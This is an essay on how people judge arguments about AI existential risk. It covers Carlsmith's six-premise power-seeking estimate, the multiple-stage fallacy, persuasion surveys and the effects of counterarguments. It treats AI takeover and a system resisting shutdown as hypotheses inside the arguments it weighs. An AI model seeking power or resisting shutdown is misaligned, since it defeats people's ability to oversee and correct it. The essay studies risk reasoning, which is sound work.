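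Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this inference in a game where the right answer can be calculated. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, but a judge cannot. One contestant wants the judge to believe that the sticks' average length is over five inches, and the other that it is under. Each may show the judge one stick. If the first contestant shows a six-inch stick, the judge should consider whether it was the longest. Assuming all whole-inch lengths are equally likely, the chance that the average exceeds five inches starts at 47%. Seeing a six-inch stick raises it to 54% if the stick was chosen at random, but lowers it to 3% if the contestant always shows the longest one.

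The 723 participants first said which stick they would expect a contestant to show, then acted as judges. A stick only one inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint backfired among the 67% who expected the strongest evidence, moving their average answer to 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The average among the others stayed at 50. So the backfire depended on what people believed about the speaker, as it should. But the first group moved too little, since someone certain that they were seeing the contestant's best stick should have answered close to 3.

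This inference does not justify most dilution, because in the dilution experiments the speaker has already given a strong argument. Harris and colleagues tested that case too. When the teacher praised James's mathematical ability and then added that he was punctual, the second remark raised his ratings. If people had averaged the two remarks, it would have lowered them, since punctuality is weaker evidence than the praise before it. A listener might still infer that the speaker has no second strong argument. But people who hear only the strong argument can infer the same thing when the speaker stops there, so this does not explain why they end up more convinced than people who hear both.

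A better excuse is that a bad argument can reveal bad judgement. If the strong argument is an advocate's account of an unpublished safety test, its force depends on the advocate's reliability. A listener who hears the advocate say something foolish might cut the strong argument's likelihood ratio from 4 to 2. Multiplying that by the weak argument's 1.2 gives 2.4, and the credence ends at 21%, almost exactly where averaging would put it. The discount is much harder to justify when listeners can check the strong argument's reasoning for themselves. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) also reports that giving more arguments makes a source seem both more expert and more intent on persuading.

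Shared assumptions are another reason not to multiply every ratio. Two arguments that each have a ratio of 4 would raise a credence of 10% to 64% if they were fully independent. If the second merely restates the first, the credence should rise only to 31%, and absorbing is the correct rule. Many arguments about AI fall in between because they share assumptions, such as that systems will become far more capable or will pursue goals. A commenter on the LessWrong post recommends breaking arguments down into their evidence and removing duplicates before counting.

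Adding a weak argument can make a case weaker than the strong argument alone if it exposes a problem with an assumption the strong one also needs. Overlap alone can cancel the benefit of the extra argument, but it does not weaken the case. Suppose an advocate claims that a chatbot's plea for freedom proves that AI systems want to survive. The listener realises that the chatbot may only be imitating human writing, and begins to doubt that such systems have goals at all. This should lower their confidence in the argument from misaligned goals, but it does not affect the argument that terrorists could use AI to make a pathogen.

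## Chains of premises and the weakest link

Listeners sometimes dismiss a whole case because one part of it is weak. This is largely right if the parts are linked premises, but it is a mistake if they are independent arguments, because refuting one leaves the others standing. The weakest-link rule, which judges a whole case by its weakest part, therefore suits only chains of premises. Even then, it can make a case look much stronger than it is. People who multiply the probabilities of the steps instead disagree about whether the result is too low.

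### What the rule gets right

Suppose an argument for an AI catastrophe has five steps. A listener gives four of them a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.2, each assuming the earlier steps are true. The probability that the whole chain holds is the product of the five numbers, 0.13. Their mean is 0.76, so a listener who averages them will feel confident in an argument that probably fails. The weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest number, gives 0.2, much closer to the correct value.

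A chain cannot be more probable than its least probable step. Even if the four strong steps became certain, the product would rise only to 0.2. But this weakest-link rule gives only an upper limit, which is a poor guide to long chains with no obviously weak step. Ten steps at 0.9 each have a product of about 0.35, well below the rule's limit of 0.9.

An advocate can gain the most by strengthening the weak step. Doubling its probability to 0.4 doubles the product to 0.26, whereas proving one of the strong steps beyond doubt would raise the product only to 0.15. A critic can halve the product by halving the probability of any step, and so can attack one premise in a debate and ignore the rest.

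The advocate could also offer a second route to the same conclusion. If the two routes are equally strong and independent, the chance that at least one holds is about 0.25. If a critic then refutes one route, the chance falls back to 0.13. The gain is smaller if the routes share a premise. If both need the same premise with a probability of 0.2, the second route raises the total only to about 0.18.

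### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to quantify such a chain is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy first released in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

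1. By 2070, people will be able to build such systems at a feasible cost (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%). The other 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised tools could do the same work without planning.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%). Carlsmith was especially unsure here, because he expected ordinary testing to expose many of the problems.
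4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%). Smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings, but he expected some developers to be reckless anyway.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%). A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from the end of human control.
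6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%, whereas the weakest-link rule would give 40% and averaging would give 64%. Carlsmith said he might add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not quite fit the premises. When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the steps.

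Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of a draft of Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published the comments and probabilities of twelve reviewers, including some that he added later. The forecasting company Good Judgment then collected answers from 21 superforecasters. The table compares Carlsmith's probabilities with the superforecasters' combined answers from 2023 and the answers of two reviewers near opposite ends of the range, the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

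| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
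| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 44% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 65% |

The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to more than 77%, and seven of them were below Carlsmith's 5%. Asking only for an overall estimate would have shown this spread but not its source. Thorstad and Kokotajlo almost agree about when such systems will be feasible and how bad a permanent loss of human power would be. Most of their disagreement comes from the third premise, where their answers differ by a factor of 750, and the fifth, where they differ by a factor of 190. The superforecasters were more inclined than Carlsmith to expect powerful systems and problems making them safe, but they thought it much less likely that those problems would become uncontrollable.

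The spread also shows how much multiplying the premises' probabilities can lower the overall estimate. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, gave each of the six premises a probability of at least 15%, but his overall estimate was 0.4%. Someone reading his answers one at a time would not guess that he thought the risk was so small.

### Distrust of long arguments

One reaction to numbers like Garfinkel's is that any argument with so many steps is probably wrong. Zoellner takes roughly this view in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*. He wants an argument that fits in a sentence or two, with every claim either self-evident or backed by evidence, because each further "therefore" is another chance to make a mistake. If each step has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, a ten-step argument has a 60% chance of containing none, and a twenty-step argument has only a 36%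 chance.

Zoellner also ignores long lists of arguments completely, on the grounds that he could write an equally long list of reasons for optimism. The arithmetic of chains does not support this separate objection, because a conclusion backed by a hundred independent arguments does not need all of them to be true. He has noticed that people choose which arguments to list, which is a good reason to give the list less weight, but not to ignore it.

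He gives the shorter arguments a little credit. Starting from a prediction market's 13% chance of doom, he counts them all together as one bit of evidence (a likelihood ratio of 2) and says this raises the probability to 30%, though the correct figure is 23%.

One commenter on his post replies that a longer argument does not necessarily have more premises. An explanation for newcomers has to introduce concepts that specialists already share, and many details only specify which argument the speaker is making. Neither adds a premise that the conclusion depends on. Another commenter accepts this but adds that leaving premises unstated does not make an argument more probable. For example, when someone argues that AI will probably be disastrous because nobody knows how to give it any particular set of values, the other commenter answers that this skips nearly all of the real argument, including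 whether AI systems will be driven by values in the first place.

Listeners should therefore count the premises an argument needs, whether or not the speaker states them. Under Zoellner's rule, speakers would benefit from hiding premises. Carlsmith defended his six steps on similar grounds, warning that a compressed argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things must be true for the conclusion to hold.

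A third commenter objects that the arguments for survival are just as incomplete as the arguments for doom. If so, a weak case for catastrophe does not by itself justify a low estimate, and the estimate depends heavily on the starting point. Zoellner starts from what he takes to be expert consensus, and this commenter starts from about 50% because nothing comparable has ever happened, so neither starting point comes from counting the steps in an argument.

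### The multiple-stage fallacy

Almost any prediction can be split into more steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of splitting a prediction into stages, giving each a cautious probability, and multiplying until the total is tiny. His main example was a 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, for a total of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

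Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis of how multi-stage forecasts go wrong. Yudkowsky says forecasters fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened, and leave out other routes to the same outcome. He says they also tend to give middling probabilities, so a motivated sceptic can lower the overall probability just by adding stages.

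Multiplying the probabilities of several steps without conditioning each on the earlier ones can cause large errors. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world handles AI carelessly, in which case each of five steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening. If the world is careful, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the five together gives about 3%. The true chance that all five happen is about 30%, because once the first steps have happened, the world is almost certainly careless and the remaining steps are likely.

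Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, accused him of this mistake. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares notes that a forecaster who wants to look reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% at each step. Six such steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between them, so Soares worried that the figure came mostly from the format. His own estimates showed a mild form of the effect. He got 77% from a three-step version of the argument and 69% when he quickly put numbers on all six steps.

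Carlsmith had foreseen some of this. An appendix to his report gives the three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he already knew his six-step answer and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. He also rewrote the argument as a list of ways humanity could avoid the catastrophe, and got 95% for survival. Soares replied that this did not answer his objection, because the new version is not a chain. Humanity survives if any one premise of the catastrophe argument fails, so cautious numbers still favour survival.

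Soares said forecasters should remove the advantage by also writing survival as a chain of conditions. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who cautiously gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. The same caution can therefore produce a risk estimate of 1.5% or 77.5%, depending on which outcome has to satisfy all the conditions.

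Carlsmith replied that some arguments really are chains. Being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery, requires all three events, so a forecaster is right to multiply the probabilities. Soares's survival chain is different because humanity might survive without one of its three conditions. For instance, a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy problem. Carlsmith also doubted that his own premises left out most of the danger, since almost any such scenario requires powerful AI, a failure to make it safe, and a loss of control that people cannot reverse. For correlated steps, he suggested making the common cause, such as general incompetence in the world's response, a premise of its own. He was, however, considering a higher probability for his fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may also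 tend to be worlds that lose control entirely. Doubling that probability alone would raise his total from 5% to 10%.

Kaufman had a personal interest in defending the method, because Yudkowsky had also criticised his estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each number conditional on the earlier steps, that the alternative routes were far too improbable to matter, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. But he agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps as vividly as if they had happened, which is a reason to trust such estimates less. The first version of his model had so many categories for "other" problems that together they had a 75% chance of causing failure.

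Kaufman defends multiplying in general by citing businesses, which estimate what fraction of people will get through each stage on the way to a purchase and do better this way than by guessing the final figure. That is fair for purchases, but a business can check its estimate for each stage against past customers, and nobody has such records for AI takeovers. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, claims that staged estimates of AI takeover are systematically too low, though the writer is only 75% confident that its claims are largely correct.

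Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the correct answer if each of them is correct, and forecasters can check their inputs by also estimating the total directly. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, although his six answers multiply to 44%, and he had raised the multiple-stage problem in his review. The superforecasters' overall figure of 1% was about five times the product of their answers. Both overall estimates are higher than the products, as Yudkowsky would predict. But direct estimates can include routes outside the six premises, and a product of group medians need not match the group's median total. Most other reviewers' totals match the product of their steps, so they probably multiplied without making a separate estimate. A better test would randomly assign people to estimate three premises, six premises, or only the final question.

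### How people judge chains and lists without multiplying

Most people who hear an AI risk argument never write down a probability for each step. Experiments on other subjects suggest that they often overestimate the chance that every step holds, which is the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) found that most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing it each time, than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The seven draws succeed only 48% of the time, but the high chance of success on each draw apparently made the whole sequence seem more likely than it was. The same error could lead an audience to overestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe when a speaker presents it as the result of seven plausible steps.

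A causal story can make the error worse. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although its scenario was one way of reaching the first group's outcome and so could not be more probable. Similarly, researchers in the expert survey gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction from AI advances in general.

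People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. Bar-Hillel's participants preferred to bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was 50% red than on getting at least one red marble in seven draws, with replacement, from a bag that was 10% red, although the second bet wins 52% of the time. By analogy, an audience may underestimate the total danger from several routes to the same outcome when each seems unlikely.

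Asking about each route separately can turn this underestimate into an overestimate. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler asked some people for the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Others judged the components separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, for a total of 73%. Tversky and Koehler called naming the components "unpacking". It reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one easier to imagine.

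Listing ways AI could destroy humanity should therefore raise an audience's estimate of the danger, and listing ways humanity could survive should lower it, unless the speaker argues against each one. *AI Survival Stories* names four ways to survive but presents difficulties with all of them, so its effect on a reader is hard to predict. The effect also depends on how likely the reader thinks each way is to work. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of saving humanity, assuming the others fail, is left with a 6% chance of destruction, while someone who gives each 20% is left with 41%. These experiments used marbles, diplomacy and causes of death, and people may respond differently to a subject they already have strong opinions about.

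### Alexander's 2016 essay experiment

In an early experiment on AI risk arguments, *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, Alexander (2016) asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, about several steps of the argument separately. He used the last digit of each reader's birth date to assign them one of five essays. Four made the case for AI risk: the first part of a popular series on the blog Wait But Why, a draft of Alexander's question-and-answer guide, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, which served as a placebo, was an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll arguing that we may not be living in a simulation.

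Alexander removed the writers' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure whose essay they had read. About 70% said they had finished the essay. His main question, which he chose in advance, was how concerned readers were about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10. He asked everyone after the reading, but only about half of them before it as well, in case people who remembered their first number felt pressure to raise it.

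Average concern rose by half a point from before reading to after. The four AI essays did not differ significantly from one another, but their readers were significantly more concerned than the placebo group.

Alexander also asked about individual steps in the argument.

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
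| human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

He identified two "weak links", human-level AI arriving this century and the jump to superintelligence within a year, and observed that the argument does not strictly need either. An AI catastrophe could come after 2100 or develop over decades. By his reading, readers most doubted steps that advocates could do without. The answers date from more than six years before the release of ChatGPT, so they are no guide to which steps an audience would doubt today.

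A low rating for a step does not show that doubt about that step limited anyone's concern. The ratings are not probabilities, so they cannot be multiplied, and people may have adjusted them to fit a conclusion they had already reached. The essays emphasised different steps, yet Alexander found little sign that any essay was especially persuasive about particular ones. He suggested that people who became more worried overall may have raised their answers at every step. If so, asking about each premise would not reveal which one had persuaded them. One commenter also found four participants who gave the maximum rating to human-level AI by 2100, to hostility and to human defeat, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2.

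A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained, and readers of every AI essay were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. But only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey completed the follow-up. If people who had lost interest in AI risk were less likely to return, the effect would look more durable than it was.

The result is hard to apply elsewhere because the sample was unusual. These people had chosen to read Alexander's blog, and 60% said they were at least fairly familiar with the debate about AI risk. Only about 2% had never heard of it. The 38% who were a little familiar with it moved by 0.8 points, which was not clearly different from the overall average.

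Another commenter suggested that readers might have raised their answers out of politeness towards a writer they liked, and wondered whether someone "less beloved" would get the same result. Alexander pointed out that people changed in the same way whether or not they had answered the questions beforehand, which makes it less likely that they were raising a number they remembered. This finding does not rule out politeness, a demand effect that comparison with the placebo group cannot remove.

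## Arguments shown with and without counterarguments

Experiments on subjects other than AI risk suggest that answering objections makes a message slightly more persuasive than ignoring them, while mentioning them without an answer makes it slightly less persuasive. In a small survey about AI risk, Americans who read arguments followed by unanswered objections mostly lowered their estimates of the danger. The objections probably contributed, but the survey did not randomly assign people to see them, so the size of their effect is uncertain.

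### Ignoring, mentioning and answering objections

A one-sided message gives only reasons for its conclusion. A two-sided message also mentions objections, and is called refutational if it answers them and non-refutational if it does not.

For example, an advocate who argues only that a capable AI system would resist shutdown is making a one-sided argument. The argument becomes non-refutational if the advocate also mentions Eric Schmidt's objection that people would turn the system off, and refutational if the advocate then replies that the system would anticipate this.

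*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises a 1999 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe, which pooled experiments on messages with and without counterarguments. Across 42 studies, messages that refuted counterarguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, messages that mentioned counterarguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of −0.05. Both differences are small, at about 0.16 and 0.10 standard deviations. An earlier experiment, *Testing a model of message sidedness*, found the same ranking across 17 different messages.

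All of these studies compared one kind of message with another, and a non-refutational message can persuade people less than a one-sided one while still moving them towards its conclusion. O'Keefe's result therefore shows that raising objections without answering them tends to make a message slightly less persuasive than leaving them out, not that it turns the audience against the message's conclusion.

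A later analysis combined two opposite effects of two-sided messages and found almost no difference on average. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed data on 30 message design choices, including whether to use a two-sided or one-sided message. For that choice, the average correlation was −0.002 across 107 studies with 20,111 participants. These are O'Keefe's 42 and 65 studies put together, so a small benefit from answering objections cancels a small cost from leaving them unanswered. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against averaging studies of different things.

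The prediction interval from the same analysis is more useful. The result of a new, similar study would probably fall within this range, which runs from −0.28 to 0.27. Some of that width comes from mixing refutational and non-refutational messages. However, O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at narrower conditions for all kinds of message choices, such as one type of audience or topic, and 90 of the 93 intervals still included both gains and losses. Unanswered objections could therefore do much more damage than average on a particular subject such as AI, or even help. The new analysis adds no post-1999 experiments on two-sided messages.

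### The AI Impacts survey

Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 people in the United States on arguments for AI risk, recruiting them through the online platform Positly. Grace described the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a September 2024 AI Impacts post. She calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says she and Young did no careful analysis or error checking.

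The study had four rounds, one with about 500 of the participants. Each participant first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a new estimate.

Ten of the eleven arguments were real, and one was a control. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* presents the real ones with selected counterarguments. The table groups all eleven by how well they raised credence in the main round and paraphrases one counterargument to each real argument.

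| Effect on credence | Argument | Main claim | A listed counterargument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic | This applies to anything that empowers people |
| Strongest | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up and spread other dangerous technologies | Inventing a weapon does not make its use likely |
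| Strongest | Speed | Events may move too fast for people to control | AI may speed up human decisions too |
| Middle | Second species | AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals | Elephants are cleverer than beetles but do not dominate them |
| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Capable systems will pursue goals that are bad for humans | It is unclear that their goals will be bad |
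| Middle | Inferiority | People will hand decisions to more competent systems and lose control | People already use superior software without losing power |
| Weak | Black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work, so they may cause large accidents | The accidents need not be large enough to threaten humanity |
| Weak | Large impacts | Very large changes bring large risks | Electricity has large impacts too |
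| Weak | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify harmful competition | It may not |
| Weak | Control | AI may contribute a great deal to music production | |
| Weakest | Expert opinion | Typical experts give extinction or a similar outcome a substantial probability, such as 5% | These experts have no record of forecasting such events |

In the first round, participants were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young eventually suspected that the counterarguments they had listed under each argument were the cause. Among the people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them.

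Grace and Young left the counterarguments out of the second and fourth rounds, and estimates rose overall. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points among people who read a real argument.

People entered their answers by typing a number, moving a slider or clicking a button for a range. Slider users changed their answers much more often in both directions, which Grace attributes to the difficulty of hitting the same number twice. She was surprised that button users changed their answers about as often as people who typed, since the buttons covered ranges as wide as 5–25%. But someone whose estimate is near 5% can switch between neighbouring buttons without really changing their mind, and people can easily remember and retype a number.

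People who used buttons also gave lower estimates before they read anything. Young suspects that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, which would be an example of partition dependence. Overall, the average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%.

Grace and Young introduced the control argument, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only described how AI might contribute to music. Readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it was the third worst at raising credence, ahead of two of the real arguments.

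Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from random noise. That may be too harsh, because a person can find it very convincing that AI will change music without thinking that this endangers anyone. Readers rated how compelling each argument was without being asked which conclusion it supported. All eleven arguments had average ratings between 2 and 3, so readers barely distinguished between them on this measure.

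The music argument is also not a neutral control. Someone who is promised an argument that AI threatens humanity, and then reads about music, may reasonably lower their estimate of the risk, just as people gave a lower rating to the student whose maths teacher praised only his punctuality. An irrelevant text not presented as an argument would have been a better control.

### How much the ranking means

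If Grace and Young divided the main round evenly, each argument had only about 45 readers. Suppose all eleven arguments were equally good, and each reader had a 20% chance of moving up and a 15% chance of moving down. For every argument, the share of readers moving up would exceed the share moving down by five percentage points on average. Luck alone would still typically put the highest- and lowest-scoring arguments about 28 points apart.

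A few odd answers can also change an argument's ranking. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%, and their comment was hard to reconcile with either answer. In a group of 45, one drop of that size lowers the average by about 0.6 percentage points, almost half of the survey's overall effect.

Regression to the mean could also have affected the results. When an unusually high or low answer is partly due to chance, the next answer tends to be closer to normal. If the 45 people who read about expert opinion happened to start high, their average would probably have fallen whatever they read.

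The ranking still shows some pattern. The three most effective arguments were about familiar human processes going wrong, such as people using dangerous tools. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of agent came next, and the arguments that Grace and Young considered worst finished near the bottom. This suggests that an audience new to the subject may accept arguments about misuse more readily than arguments about AI takeover, but a larger study could easily produce a different order.

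### Did the objections reverse the effect?

The falls in the rounds with counterarguments are unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 28 people who moved, 21 went down and 7 went up. If both directions had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The share who moved up was also lower than in the main round (25% compared with 57% of those who moved), and that difference is also unlikely to be due to chance.

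The survey is better evidence that people moved down when they saw counterarguments than that they moved up when they did not. In a round of 500 people who saw no counterarguments, about 100 (20%) moved up and about 75 (15%) moved down. A gap that large would arise about 7% of the time if both directions were equally likely. The second round also showed a rise, but it had at most about 30 people.

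Grace and Young did not randomly assign people to see the objections, so the rounds might have differed in other ways too. In the rounds with objections, 70% of people changed their answer, twice the share in the main round. The objections may have given more people a reason to reconsider. If people used the sliders more in those rounds, that would also have increased the movement, but it would not explain why most of it was downwards.

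Regression to the mean does not explain the direction either. If a person's two answers are equally noisy and nothing else changes, each is equally likely to be the higher one, so rises and falls across the whole group should roughly balance, even if everyone who started at 90% came down. Regression distorts results when researchers select people by their first answer, but the count of 21 to 7 included everyone.

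People's second answers might be lower because they had spent a few minutes thinking about a question they had first answered carelessly. But people in the main round had the same chance to think, and slightly more of them moved up. A demand effect could explain some of the difference between the rounds, since objections make it less obvious which way the researcher expects answers to move. That might remove an artificial rise, but it would not make answers fall.

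The counterarguments probably did lower people's estimates, though with only 40 people the size of the drop is uncertain. It is less clear that they left people less worried than if they had read nothing relevant, which would be a true reversal, because no group in those rounds read only an irrelevant text.

A reversal would be a much larger effect than the averages O'Keefe found, but the survey material was also unusual. In an ordinary non-refutational message, an advocate mentions an objection and then continues arguing for the conclusion. Survey readers saw a short argument followed by one or more objections, and the text ended there. On AI Impacts' list, the argument from large impacts is two sentences long, and its counterarguments are several times as long. Readers might see these counterarguments as more like a rebuttal than a concession.

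In the discussion on AI Impacts, one commenter found it "embarrassing (as a human)" that counterarguments could reverse the direction of the effect so dramatically, and suggested following each counterargument with a response. This might simply reverse the direction again, but the commenter hoped it would cancel the effect of merely seeing an objection and leave readers with a fuller understanding. O'Keefe's results give some reason to expect such responses to help the advocate, but do not show that readers would understand more.

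### When a lower estimate is reasonable

A reader can reasonably become less worried after reading a fair summary of an argument and the objections to it. Suppose the argument has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for that reader, and the objections together have a ratio of 0.6. The combined ratio is 0.9, so a credence of 11% should fall to 10%. The reader could sincerely rate the argument as fairly compelling and still become less worried.

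A reader's response also depends on what they expected. Many people have heard that famous scientists fear AI and may assume these scientists have a very strong argument. If the argument turns out to be four short steps with an obvious doubt about the second, these readers' credence should fall. A reader who had assumed the fear came only from films might raise theirs after reading the same page.

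It is harder to justify a whole audience's belief predictably rising when objections are left out and falling when they are included. Almost every argument on a disputed subject has objections, and a careful reader of a one-sided message allows for the missing ones. Seeing them should then make little difference on average, because some will be stronger than expected and others weaker. Readers who see objections without replies should likewise allow for the missing replies. If the difference in the survey is real, people probably gave too much weight to what they were shown, but the difference doesn't show which group ended up closer to the truth.

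### The appeal to expert opinion

The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising credence. Grace found this interesting because people constantly use the argument in public to justify concern about AI. The survey's version was that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction.

The commenter who wanted answers to the objections also proposed an explanation for this. People may state higher estimates than they believe, since the world would look quite different if the median American truly expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. When they then read that experts say 5%, they move towards that number, which for most participants meant moving down.

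People who sincerely reported their first estimate could also have good reason to lower it. A reader who gives the experts' figure of 5% the same weight as their own estimate should move from 24% down to 14.5%, or from 11% down to 8%, but from 1% up to 3%. Grace and Young's data could test this explanation, because it predicts that people who started below 5% moved up. With about 45 readers, the argument's last place could also be partly due to chance.

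The result depends on the particular number cited as much as on its coming from experts. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the range as "0.4% to 5%", which should lower people's estimates further. Another wording on AI Impacts puts the median machine learning researcher's estimate at 5–10%. An advocate could honestly cite the mean from the 2023 expert survey, 16.2% for the general question, which is above the median participant's initial estimate.

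Advocates may instead use the 5% figure to show that extinction is possible. A reader on AI Impacts pointed out that such a number cannot be meant to show that extinction is likely. For someone who thinks the whole idea is science fiction, learning that typical experts take a 5% chance seriously could be a good reason to pay attention. But an audience that already puts the chance at 11% has accepted that extinction is possible.

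How much a careful listener should defer to experts depends on what else the listener knows. A listener with no time to study the subject has little else to go on. One who has already read the main arguments should give the experts less additional weight, because many experts base their views on the same arguments. AI Impacts' own counterargument, that expertise in building AI systems doesn't show an ability to forecast society decades ahead, also has some force.

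### Answering objections in advance

Inoculation means warning people that they will meet an objection and answering it before they do. The name comes from vaccination, because a weakened attack is supposed to prepare people for a stronger one. An advocate might tell an audience, "You will hear that we can just turn it off," and explain what is wrong with this before a critic raises the objection. A refutational message becomes an inoculation when it is meant to protect a belief against a later attack.

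McGuire (1961) compared two ways of protecting a belief against a later attack. A supportive defence gave reasons for the belief, and a refutational defence raised objections and answered them. Participants read defences of about 600 words and marked their agreement with statements of the belief on a 15-point scale. In McGuire's experiments from this period, refutational defences generally protected beliefs better.

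McGuire mostly used beliefs that almost nobody had ever questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People had never needed to defend these beliefs, so a little practice could help a great deal. The benefit could be much smaller for AI risk claims, because many listeners do not already accept them and many have heard them dismissed as science fiction.

Even a warning alone may make people harder to persuade. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) describes an earlier review of 12 studies, in which people who had been warned were less persuaded by the message that followed. The average correlation was 0.18, about twice O'Keefe's effect for refutational messages. Other reviewers had concluded that the effects of warnings vary widely with the details.

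A bare warning can make people more resistant to an argument without helping them judge it, because it contains no information about whether the argument is sound. It can therefore protect people from good arguments as well as bad ones. Sceptics can use inoculation as easily as advocates can, by warning an audience about frightening stories of AI takeover. A speaker may also choose to answer a weak version of an objection, and listeners who later hear the strong version may think they already know what is wrong with it.

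### Which side people hear first

The order in which someone hears an argument and an objection should not usually affect their final credence, because likelihood ratios multiply to the same result in any order. For example, a listener might start with a credence of 10% and hear an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 and an objection with a ratio of 0.5. Their credence rises to 25% and then falls to 14% if the argument comes first, or falls to 5% and then rises to the same 14% if the objection comes first.

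Audiences sometimes favour the first message, which psychologists call a primacy effect, and sometimes the last, a recency effect. In a 1959 experiment with material from a jury trial, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell found that the effect depended on timing. The first side had the advantage when the two sides were presented one right after the other and people gave their verdict a week later. When the sides were presented a week apart and people gave their verdict right after the second, the second side had the advantage, probably because people had forgotten much of the first.

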